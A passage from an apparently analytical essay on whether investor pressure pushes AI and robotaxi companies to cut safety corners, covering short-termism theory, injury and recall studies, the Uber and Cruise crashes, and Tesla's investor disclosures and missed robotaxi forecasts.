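The model fits young AI companies less well. Stein points out that investors can learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings, so *w* is close to zero and the pressure to inflate earnings is weaker. Investors must then judge such companies by other signs, such as user numbers, revenue growth or the date of the next model. If they treat a prompt launch as evidence that a laboratory will be among the winners, its managers have the same reason to launch on time that other managers have to inflate earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) study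 the related problem of how companies' strategies interact with shifts in the stock market's emphasis between growth and profit margins.

Some evidence is consistent with the model. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which companies demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justified, and gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Stein describes a case at Analog Devices, an American semiconductor company. In the early 1980s it invested in small technology firms whose losses didn't appear in its own profits. After a 1985 change in accounting rules made those losses visible, its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. Its own research spending kept growing, so it hadn't lost interest in new technology. One company proves little, but the technology firms' prospects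 didn't obviously change along with the accounting rules.

The economist Michael Jensen, by contrast, thought pressure from shareholders stopped managers from wasting money on projects that mainly benefited the managers themselves. Stein accepts that pressure can do this, but doubts that it removes only the bad projects, since investors don't know everything that managers know. A laboratory's safety team could be a valuable investment or a costly way to improve the laboratory's reputation, and shareholders may struggle to tell which.

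### Pay and the threat of dismissal

Shares reward a manager for raising the company's value, while options reward only increases above a set level. In the first example, suppose a manager has options on 1 per cent of the company that pay out only on value above $0.9 billion. They would be worth $1 million under the slow plan, and $3 million under the fast plan if it succeeds, or $2.7 million on average. The fast plan therefore raises the expected value of shareholders' stakes by 8 per cent but nearly triples the manager's expected reward. A company can also reward deployment directly, as Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk does with a target for robotaxis in service. Large shareholdings can instead make managers cautious, because someone whose whole fortune is in one company has more to lose from its collapse than a shareholder with investments in many companies.

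Shareholders who can replace the board can also replace a manager who refuses to hurry. The threat may work even on managers who don't much mind losing their jobs. A manager who expects a successor to launch immediately can't prevent the launch by refusing, so they may decide to stay and launch after at least some testing.

### Evidence from injuries and product recalls

AI companies publish too little about their safety work for anyone to compare it with the financial pressure on them. Workplace injuries allow a better test of how financial pressure affects safety, because many American employers must record them in the same way.

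Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that exactly met or narrowly beat stock market analysts' earnings forecasts with other companies. Many companies that just reach the forecast have strained to do so. The researchers matched company accounts to government injury records from 2002 to 2011 for 35,350 yearly observations of individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to their article, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers as *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just reached the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, OHS Insider reported. That is a difference of roughly 12 per cent, or 46 more injuries a year among 10,000 workers. With other factors held constant, the estimates ranged from 5 to 15 per cent.

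The comparison group includes companies that missed the forecast. If bad management explained the result, those companies should have had the most injuries, but they had fewer than companies that barely met it. Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the extra injuries coincided with higher output per worker and cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. They didn't observe anyone deciding to cut safety, and a rush of orders could raise both earnings and injuries.

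Financial pressure had a weaker effect on injuries in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. These companies had a stronger reason to notice injuries. Someone harmed by a chatbot usually has no union and may never discover the cause, so financial pressure could have a larger effect on safety in AI.

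Debt seems to have a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6 per cent higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 per cent higher. They compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as a steelworks and an office, can't explain the result. Injuries also didn't predict later debt. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw don't regard this part of their work as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

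They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let American companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits, compared with similar workplaces at companies that didn't.
- In 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due struggled to borrow again, and their injuries rose.
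- As oil prices rose during the 2000s, oil companies had more cash, and injuries fell at workplaces they owned outside the oil business.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a large increase in cash flow, again one standard deviation, would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 per cent. The largest estimate comes from the financial crisis comparison, which is the weakest because the two groups of workplaces already differed and their injury rates had been following different trends. The oil comparison involves only 19 oil companies. But the three groups of companies had little in common, so some other cause is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all of them.

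Injuries also cost shareholders money. Cohn and Wardlaw associate each additional injury with a loss of about $99,000 in the company's value, though they warn that this figure rests on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. A shortage of money, unlike limited liability, can explain those cuts. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw explains that companies in trouble tend to pay their lenders before they spend on things whose benefits come slowly and are hard to value.

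Lenders may even cause safety cuts themselves. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain a say in how managers run it, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous afterwards. Of all the evidence here, this finding comes closest to showing that investors change safety through their power over managers. But it concerns lenders, who want their money back and gain little if the company eventually dominates its market.

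The evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers discuss safety more often in calls with investors. Analysts can evidently make a company safer by asking about safety and more dangerous by setting a target it can barely reach. Which effect is stronger in AI may depend on whether analysts know enough to ask about safety.

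Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt had more frequent and more severe product recalls. They used two sudden falls in industries' cash flow to check that financial trouble came first, and also found more recalls at companies with a lot of debt falling due when the financial crisis began. Their preliminary draft, *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and other goods from 2006 to 2010. In that sample, how closely a chief executive's pay followed the share price made no clear difference to recalls. Recalls were more common where the chief executive earned far more than the next layer of managers, which gives those managers a strong incentive to compete for the top job,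 and less common where long-term institutions owned more of the shares.

A recall shows both that a product had a fault and that the company admitted it. Ball and Mills studied 584 voluntary recalls at 125 companies and found that companies were 77 per cent more likely to issue a recall in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure (reported in Carrier Management, 2022). New chief executives can blame their predecessors, while those who have been in the job longer may prefer to wait. So a company with few recalls may have safe products or a chief executive who fears for their job. The same problem would affect any count of incidents that AI companies report voluntarily.

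How far these results apply to AI is uncertain, because they concern mostly established companies and accidents common enough for managers to learn from. The airline industry is the closest parallel to robotaxis. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower profit margins, though debt mattered only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. The effects are also fairly small. A 12 per cent increase would raise a 10 per cent chance of an unsafe release to 11.2 per cent, a far smaller change than those in the theoretical models of AI races. The studies support the claim that financial pressure weakens safety, whatever causes the pressure, but none of them measures what investors believed about future market shares.

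### Investors who lose from a race

Investors who own shares in several competing companies can lose when those companies race. In the earlier example based on the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that launches first keeps 70 per cent of the market. If firm A launches while firm B waits, A's expected profit rises from 0.4725 to 0.5435, but B's falls from 0.4725 to 0.3015. An investor with equal stakes in both firms loses, and so does one whose stake in B is half the size of their stake in A. If B is going to launch anyway, A can raise its expected profit by 0.121 by launching too, but B's falls by the same amount, so an investor with equal stakes neither gains nor loses.

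Many investors have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so shared ownership could be an important restraint, but it is less clear that investors could use it. A common owner would have to persuade both companies to wait, and an agreement between rivals to delay their products might break competition law. The companies' managers face the same difficulty. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on how hard it would be to enforce an agreement to slow down.

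Some common owners profit from the race in another way. According to the BIS, chip makers and cloud companies buy shares in laboratories, which then promise to buy chips or computing power from them. Suppose a chip maker owns 5 per cent of each of two laboratories, and a race lowers the value of each by $10 billion. The chip maker loses $1 billion on its shares. But if the race leads each laboratory to buy $5 billion more of its chips, and half of that is profit, the chip maker earns an extra $5 billion. It would want the race to continue, even though it owns equal stakes in both laboratories.

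### Plentiful money and controlling founders

A company with plenty of money can afford to take more care over safety. In Stein's model, cash reserves reduce the pressure on managers because they don't need to impress investors before the next sale of shares. Consistent with this, Cohn and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell when companies received a windfall. If investors who expect a single winner give a laboratory several years' funding in advance, that money could pay for more testing.

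This protection ends when the money runs out. A laboratory that spends its funding on hiring and testing can slow down later, but one that signs larger contracts for computing power will soon need more revenue or more investors. In the working paper on the investment race, companies overcommit because the prize is large. Investors' optimism can therefore leave a laboratory financially comfortable when it raises the money but desperate for more two years later.

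Founders who hold a majority of the votes don't need to fear dismissal, and neither do managers whose board answers to someone other than ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's board partly does, because a trust helps choose the directors. These arrangements resemble the takeover defences that Stein describes, which also let managers ignore the current share price. But even a founder with every vote has to persuade investors to buy new shares when the company needs money, and a laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars must do so often.

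Voting control also protects founders from investors who want them to slow down. If the founder believes the winner will take everything, shareholders who fear an accident can sell their shares but can't stop a launch.

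## Uber and Cruise: schedules, funding and two crashes

Robotaxi companies seldom publish the discussions behind their test schedules, but a lawsuit and two serious crashes made internal messages, emails and safety records from Uber and Cruise public. Both companies spent heavily to compete with Waymo, and each stopped developing robotaxis within three years of its crash. The records show a good deal about managers' fear of rivals but much less about the companies' investors.

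### Uber's fear of Google

Google invested in Uber in 2013, and Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, expected to offer Google's self-driving cars through Uber's app. In 2014 he heard rumours that Google was planning a rival ride-hailing service. A company with driverless cars could charge less than one that paid drivers, and Kalanick once called the technology "existential" for Uber, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). In 2015 he hired robotics engineers from Carnegie Mellon University to build a competing car. His concern about Google had some basis, since jurors at a later trial saw internal Google documents with plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025, CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle* reported.

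Waymo brought that case in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken trade secrets when he left Google to found a start-up. Uber bought the start-up a few months later for $680 million. Uber denied using any Google technology, but had to hand over text messages between Levandowski and Kalanick. In February 2016 Levandowski wrote that "second place is first looser", and Kalanick agreed. Levandowski later wrote that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find". In June 2016 Kalanick told him that a partnership with Alphabet was off, and Levandowski replied that at least they now knew it was "a zero sum game", according to Axios' *Uber releases the Travis Kalanick and Anthony Levandowski text messages* (2017).

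The messages show that both men saw robotaxis as a contest with one winner. They link the hurry to rivals and don't mention investors. It is less clear that "shortcuts" meant skipping tests. The Drive reported that Waymo's lawyers took the word as evidence that Kalanick would break the law to win. Their case was about stolen designs, not road safety. Kalanick testified that he first heard the line about second place from his school football coach.

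In June 2017, investors pressed Kalanick to resign because they were worried about legal trouble, including Waymo's lawsuit, and other scandals. This is the best-documented investor pressure before the crash, and it was directed against an aggressive chief executive. However, nobody has shown that the investors asked about the test cars. Uber settled with Waymo in February 2018 by giving it shares then worth about $245 million, which slightly increased its main rival's stake in Uber.

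### One operator instead of two

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017. He considered closing the self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), but became convinced it mattered to Uber's long-term prospects, according to the New York Times, as quoted by Boing Boing (2018). In early October, Uber's board cleared the way for a large investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, and committed the company to listing its shares by 2019.

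That same autumn, ATG began sending out its test cars with one operator instead of two. Until then, one person watched the road, ready to take over, while a second sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. ATG replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, that this was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). ATG's total test distance rose from one million miles in September 2017 to more than three million by March 2018.

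Some employees objected at the time, telling managers that a person alone in the car would find it harder to stay alert for hours, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. Uber replied that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe, and that it had made the change slowly.

ATG mentioned neither investors nor rivals in its explanation. The change to one operator does fit Uber's schedule, since the company wanted to launch a service "as quickly as possible" and had set December 2018 as its target in Arizona. Morris (2018), a journalist, inferred in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that a delay to the cars might also delay the share offering. The board's promise to list the company came in the same weeks as the change, but no published document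 connects them.

Uber was also far behind Waymo. In early 2018 it was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per operator intervention, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 in California. Companies count interventions differently, which exaggerates the gap, but people at Uber must have known that Waymo was ahead.

### A smooth ride for the chief executive

Khosrowshahi planned to visit Arizona in April 2018 and ride in one of the cars. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees later that year and read internal emails. It reported that the unit's leaders badly wanted the ride to go well and feared he might still cancel the project. Directors were earning about $1 million a year, and some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly.

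In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers goals for a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018, including no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

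The engineers said they made the change for safety, because the software often detected dangers that weren't there and braking hard for nothing could cause a crash. They expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. Uber later gave the NTSB a similar explanation. One employee told Business Insider that the change would also make the ride smoother. Both explanations could be true, since braking for false alarms is both dangerous and unpleasant. It is harder to defend making the car depend entirely on the operator's attention just after removing the second person who might have noticed a lapse.

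Uber then funded ATG, which had no outside shareholders of its own, so Khosrowshahi was effectively its investor. This resembles Stein's model, in which managers improve what investors can see at the expense of what investors can't. Khosrowshahi could feel whether a ride was smooth, but he couldn't judge from one ride how well the software recognised pedestrians at night. This is the best evidence in either case that dependence on a funder influenced engineering decisions. But the managers feared losing their budget, which could happen whether or not the market was winner-take-most.

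Uber told Business Insider that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since ended them. It also conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers praise a team for the distance its cars travel without human help, an operator has a reason not to brake.

A few days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed senior managers to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, Fortune (2018) reported.

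### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching in self-driving mode. NTSB investigators used the car's own data to reconstruct what happened:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
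| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either still or moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first still and then moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | Held back from braking for one second |
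| 0.2 | A bicycle directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0 | | Hit her at 39 mph |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

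Uber built in the one-second pause to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that would avoid a collision completely. Otherwise it would slow gently and alert the operator. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. By a rough calculation, braking from that point as hard as the system allowed would have reduced the speed at impact to about 20 mph, if the brakes took hold quickly.

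Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switch off in self-driving mode. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo said the system was disabled because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands, and they did not mention investors or rivals.

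The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB therefore gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

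ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they watched between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, and they dismissed nine.

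A shortage of money can't easily explain these gaps, since ATG was spending at least $600 million a year and could have afforded a safety department. Haste explains the single operator better than it explains the missing safety plan, because writing a plan would have caused little delay. Inexperience may explain more. ATG's leaders came from robotics research and software, where mistakes rarely kill anyone.

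Uber's response suggests what it could have done earlier. In the nine months before it resumed testing in December 2018, it changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause, put a second person back in each car and created an independent safety department. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But the changes don't prove that rivalry had made Uber cut corners, because the crash had also taught it how dangerous its cars were, and it needed Pennsylvania's permission to test there again.

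Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### Uber's investors after the crash

Investors kept funding Uber after the crash. Toyota put $500 million into the company in August 2018, while the test cars were still off public roads. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in ATG itself, at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Scoop's *Toyota, DENSO and SoftBank to Invest $1 Billion in Uber ATG*. Their stated aim was to "accelerate the development and commercialization" of automated rides (Toyota, 2019). The NTSB was still investigating the crash when they agreed to the deal.

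Uber was then about to sell shares to the public. The previous September, ATG's senior managers had heard at a meeting that "we need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw. Either the share offering or a wish to repair ATG's reputation would explain the date, but neither appears in the quoted words. The deadline didn't lead to a reckless return. ATG restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and was still confined to it in November 2019.

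In the prospectus for the offering, Uber (2019) warned investors that Waymo already had a commercial service and that other competitors might launch before Uber did. Uber had lost $3 billion from its operations in 2018. But its forecast was more sober than Kalanick's, because it expected human drivers and self-driving cars to work side by side for a long time, which made being first less urgent. Securities law requires companies to list their risks, so the warning is poor evidence that managers were hurrying because of rivals.

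Uber also disclosed that Alphabet and SoftBank, its largest shareholder, had put substantial money into some of its competitors. SoftBank's Vision Fund already owned part of Cruise when it invested in ATG. The fund stood to gain if robotaxis succeeded, but had less reason than other shareholders to care which of the two companies succeeded first.

In December 2020 Uber agreed to give ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invest $400 million in Aurora, in return for about a quarter of the combined company. The decision was clearly financial, as the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber was trying to become profitable. Uber now offers other companies' robotaxis through its app. Kalanick's belief that Uber had to own the technology to survive has not proved correct so far, but by then it had shaped five years of decisions.

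### SoftBank's second payment to Cruise

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. On 31 May 2018, ten weeks after Herzberg's death, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. The fund would pay $900 million when the deal closed and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment. Fortune (2018) reported that the SoftBank partner who announced the deal praised both Cruise's speed and its approach to safety, and that the two sides agreed that neither could seek to cash out for seven years.

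Cruise delayed its robotaxi service for more than two years, even though a $1.35 billion payment that depended on deployment seemed likely to make it launch too soon. It had planned to open the service in San Francisco in 2019, but in July of that year it announced that it would miss the date because the cars needed more testing. It didn't offer driverless rides to the public until early 2022.

Two things may have weakened the incentive. As announced, the second payment had no deadline, so a delay would have meant getting the money later, not losing it. Cruise also had other sources of funding, including GM, Honda, Microsoft and Walmart. In the earlier example of a robotaxi company with a December deadline, the company launched early only because missing the milestone would have been ruinous.

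When the driverless service began, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and interim chief executive, wrote publicly that SoftBank had agreed to pay "when we started operating fully driverless cars" and that Cruise had "officially hit that milestone", according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. This is the most direct documented link between a launch and an investor in either company's history. It shows that the launch triggered the payment, but not that Cruise launched early to get it.

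SoftBank never made the payment. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself, according to IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise*. GM said in a US securities filing, quoted by Fortune (2022), that SoftBank kept no rights in Cruise. The milestone therefore can't explain anything Cruise did in the 18 months before its crash.

### The expansion of 2023

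GM had already told its shareholders in October 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise later set a revenue target of $1 billion for 2025. To reach both figures, Cruise would have had to more than double its revenue every year from 2025 to 2030.

GM's buyout of SoftBank also ended a debate about whether Cruise would go public. Cruise instead let employees sell some of their shares at regular intervals, at a price estimated by an outside firm. This gave them a personal interest in Cruise's current value, much as a listing would have. No published document ties the scheme to a safety decision.

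In 2023 Cruise expanded from San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin to several other cities, including Houston, Dallas and Miami. Vogt told stock market analysts in July that a city could absorb several thousand Cruise cars. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials complained that stalled robotaxis had blocked fire engines. A week later a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

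GM and Cruise executives presented the forecasts to shareholders and analysts, which ties the planned scale of the expansion to investors. The forecasts don't show that Cruise skipped tests to meet them. The closest evidence on that point is a November 2023 New York Times report that Cruise insiders blamed the company's troubles on a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. They said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo, a rival, as Uber had dominated Lyft. That is a belief about a winner-take-most market, but it was held by a founder rather than an investor, and the insiders were speaking after the crash.

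Cruise's explanation was that its cars were already safer than human drivers. In July 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements that called humans terrible drivers. Its managers may well have believed that the cars were safer, but they also had strong commercial reasons to believe it.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and drove away. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the correct response was to pull over, so the car drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, as Cruise later acknowledged. She survived with serious injuries.

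Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials the next day. They played a video of the crash, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing the part where the car dragged the woman. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise also kept giving journalists an incomplete account after its staff knew the full one.

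Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents, according to *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024). Cruise filed their full report with the utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Carscoops reported that they blamed, among other things, poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for a crash another driver had started. However, the evidence did not establish that they intended to deceive regulators during the briefings, according to CBT News.

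Withholding safety information counts as cutting a corner, and the lawyers linked this instance to Cruise's reputation with the press and public. They did not list investors or rivals among the main causes. That is only weak evidence that investors played no part, because Cruise was paying the lawyers and had asked them to examine the crash and how the company communicated afterwards, not why it had expanded so quickly. Luu, a software engineer who published a condensed version of the report, thought Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies. If so, ordinary habits in the software industry could explain much of the withholding.

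The authorities judged Cruise's honesty more harshly. On 24 October 2023 the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

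The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost that much roughly every seven hours in 2023, when its losses totaled $2.7 billion. The suspension did far more damage, because it stopped the growth that GM had promised its shareholders. A company that feared such a suspension had a strong financial reason to avoid crashes, but also a reason to play down any that happened.

GM, which had largely let Cruise run itself, replaced nearly all of its management and cut almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024). *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM blamed poor leadership for the mishandled response. Cruise later resumed limited testing with human drivers but never again carried paying passengers without them. On 10 December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, GM announced it would stop funding robotaxis.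 It cited the time and money the business would still need and the growing competition. Competition had become a reason to quit because Cruise was by then so far behind Waymo.

### The limits of two crashes

Most of these records exist because of crashes, which makes it hard to tell whether investor pressure causes crashes. Suppose investors put equal pressure on ten robotaxi companies, the pressure has no effect, and two of them have crashes through bad luck. Investigators will open the files of those two and find pressure in both. The files of the other eight would show the same pressure without a crash, but nobody has a legal reason to open them. Waymo is the obvious comparison, but no court or safety agency has published a similar record of how it set its test schedule.

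The people who gathered the evidence also had different aims. Waymo's lawyers wanted messages about beating Google, the NTSB wanted the causes of one collision, and Quinn Emanuel wanted to know who had told regulators what. None of them was asking how funding affected deployment, so they could easily have missed a link to investors. Business Insider did ask why Uber's engineers were in a hurry, but its sources spoke after a death, when people tend to give earlier warnings more weight and may want to blame someone else.

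The cases are better at showing what is possible. Managers at Uber saw the market as a zero-sum contest, and employees described preparing a test car to please the person who controlled their budget. The cases can also count against particular explanations. Cruise delayed its launch while SoftBank's $1.35 billion was pending, and expanded fastest after SoftBank had left. If investors hurried Cruise in 2023, the pressure must have come through GM and its forecasts. The best place to look for evidence of it would be the documents in which GM and Cruise agreed how many cars to put on the road that year, but neither company has published them.

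## What robotaxi companies tell investors about speed and safety

Self-driving companies other than Uber and Cruise have kept most of their internal documents private, so the best public record of their plans is what they told investors. Anyone can compare those statements with what the companies later deployed.

### What securities law makes companies disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The test concerns harm to shareholders. If a robotaxi crash caused $40 million of damage and the company expected to pay $1 million of it, the company would have to consider the $1 million and any effect on its permits and sales when deciding what to disclose, but not the other $39 million. Filings are therefore a better guide to a company's liability than to the harm other people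 suffer.

The financial effect of a recall also depends on the company's size. A $100 million recall could ruin a start-up, but it would cost Waymo's parent, Alphabet, only about a thousandth of its 2024 profit of about $100 billion, and Alphabet might not need to mention it to investors.

Companies must also list risk factors in their annual reports, and they list many. A 1995 law protects companies from many lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, but the protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings. An executive can therefore give analysts an ambitious launch date while the company warns in its annual report that it may miss that date. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by shareholders who accused Tesla of exaggerating its self-driving technology, partly because some of the statements were about future plans.

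Much of the resulting text is boilerplate. In its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, Tesla used the same sentence to warn of delays to future AI products. In the 2025 report, it also told investors that its discussion of risks was "not an indication that any such risks have occurred", though some had, since Tesla acknowledged elsewhere in the report that people had died in collisions involving its cars. A warning repeated every year reveals little about that year, so changes in wording and differences between companies are more useful.

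### Tesla's dependence on self-driving

Tesla (2024) told investors that its future business depended "in large part on increasing the production of mass-market vehicles". A year later, the same sentence in Tesla's *Form 10-K* (2025) listed "driver assistance systems and autonomous driving solutions" first and car production second, and it named the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service between the two reports, so the change partly reflects a new business, but it also fits the way investors now value the company.

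Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, which made the company worth about $1.45 trillion. Su Yang (2026) reported in Tencent News that its third-quarter profit was $787 million, down 43 per cent from a year earlier. At that rate, the company was worth about 460 times its annual profit. Car sales can hardly explain the price, since Tesla delivered slightly fewer cars than a year earlier. Bloomberg's *Tesla Sales Outlook Darkens Despite Musk's Self-Driving Euphoria* (2026) attributed the shares' rise in late 2025 largely to Elon Musk's promotion of AI and robotics. But the price doesn't show that investors expect Tesla to shut out its rivals, and some investors may be paying for its humanoid robots.

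In its risk factor on competition, Tesla warned of lost sales, lower prices and a smaller market share, as a carmaker would in any year. It didn't tell investors that it must be first, whereas Uber warned in its prospectus that rivals might launch robotaxis before it did. This difference is weak evidence of what Tesla's managers believe, since a company has little reason to tell investors that it is behind.

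Tesla's report comes closest to describing pressure from investors where it discusses the company's reputation. Tesla wrote that it must keep the confidence of investors and analysts, that delays could make this harder, and that losing their confidence could hurt its ability to raise money. It also warned that its shares could fall sharply if it missed its own forecasts. However, Tesla had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its operations brought in $1.5 billion more that quarter than it spent on them and on new equipment. Tesla doesn't need a robotaxi launch to pay its bills, so if investors hurry it, they probably do so through its share price and Musk's pay.

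### Tesla's forecasts and the Austin launch

Musk has been forecasting robotaxis for years:

| Date of forecast | What Musk or Tesla expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Over a million cars able to work as robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025 |
| January 2025 | A paid service in Austin in June, with no one supervising the car | The service opened in June, with a safety monitor in each car |
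| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car |
| October 2025 | No safety monitors in much of Austin by the end of the year, and service in eight to ten metropolitan areas | Rides without a monitor began in Austin in January 2026, and in Dallas and Houston in April |
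| October 2026 | The first Cybercabs may reach private customers by the end of 2026 | Not yet known |

These missed deadlines are evidence against the simplest version of the investor claim, that public deadlines force companies to deploy. Tesla let its 2020 deadline pass and waited five more years, apparently without losing investors' confidence. In its report for 2025, Tesla admitted that its past forecasts had sometimes been wrong, but its only example was the timing of new production lines.

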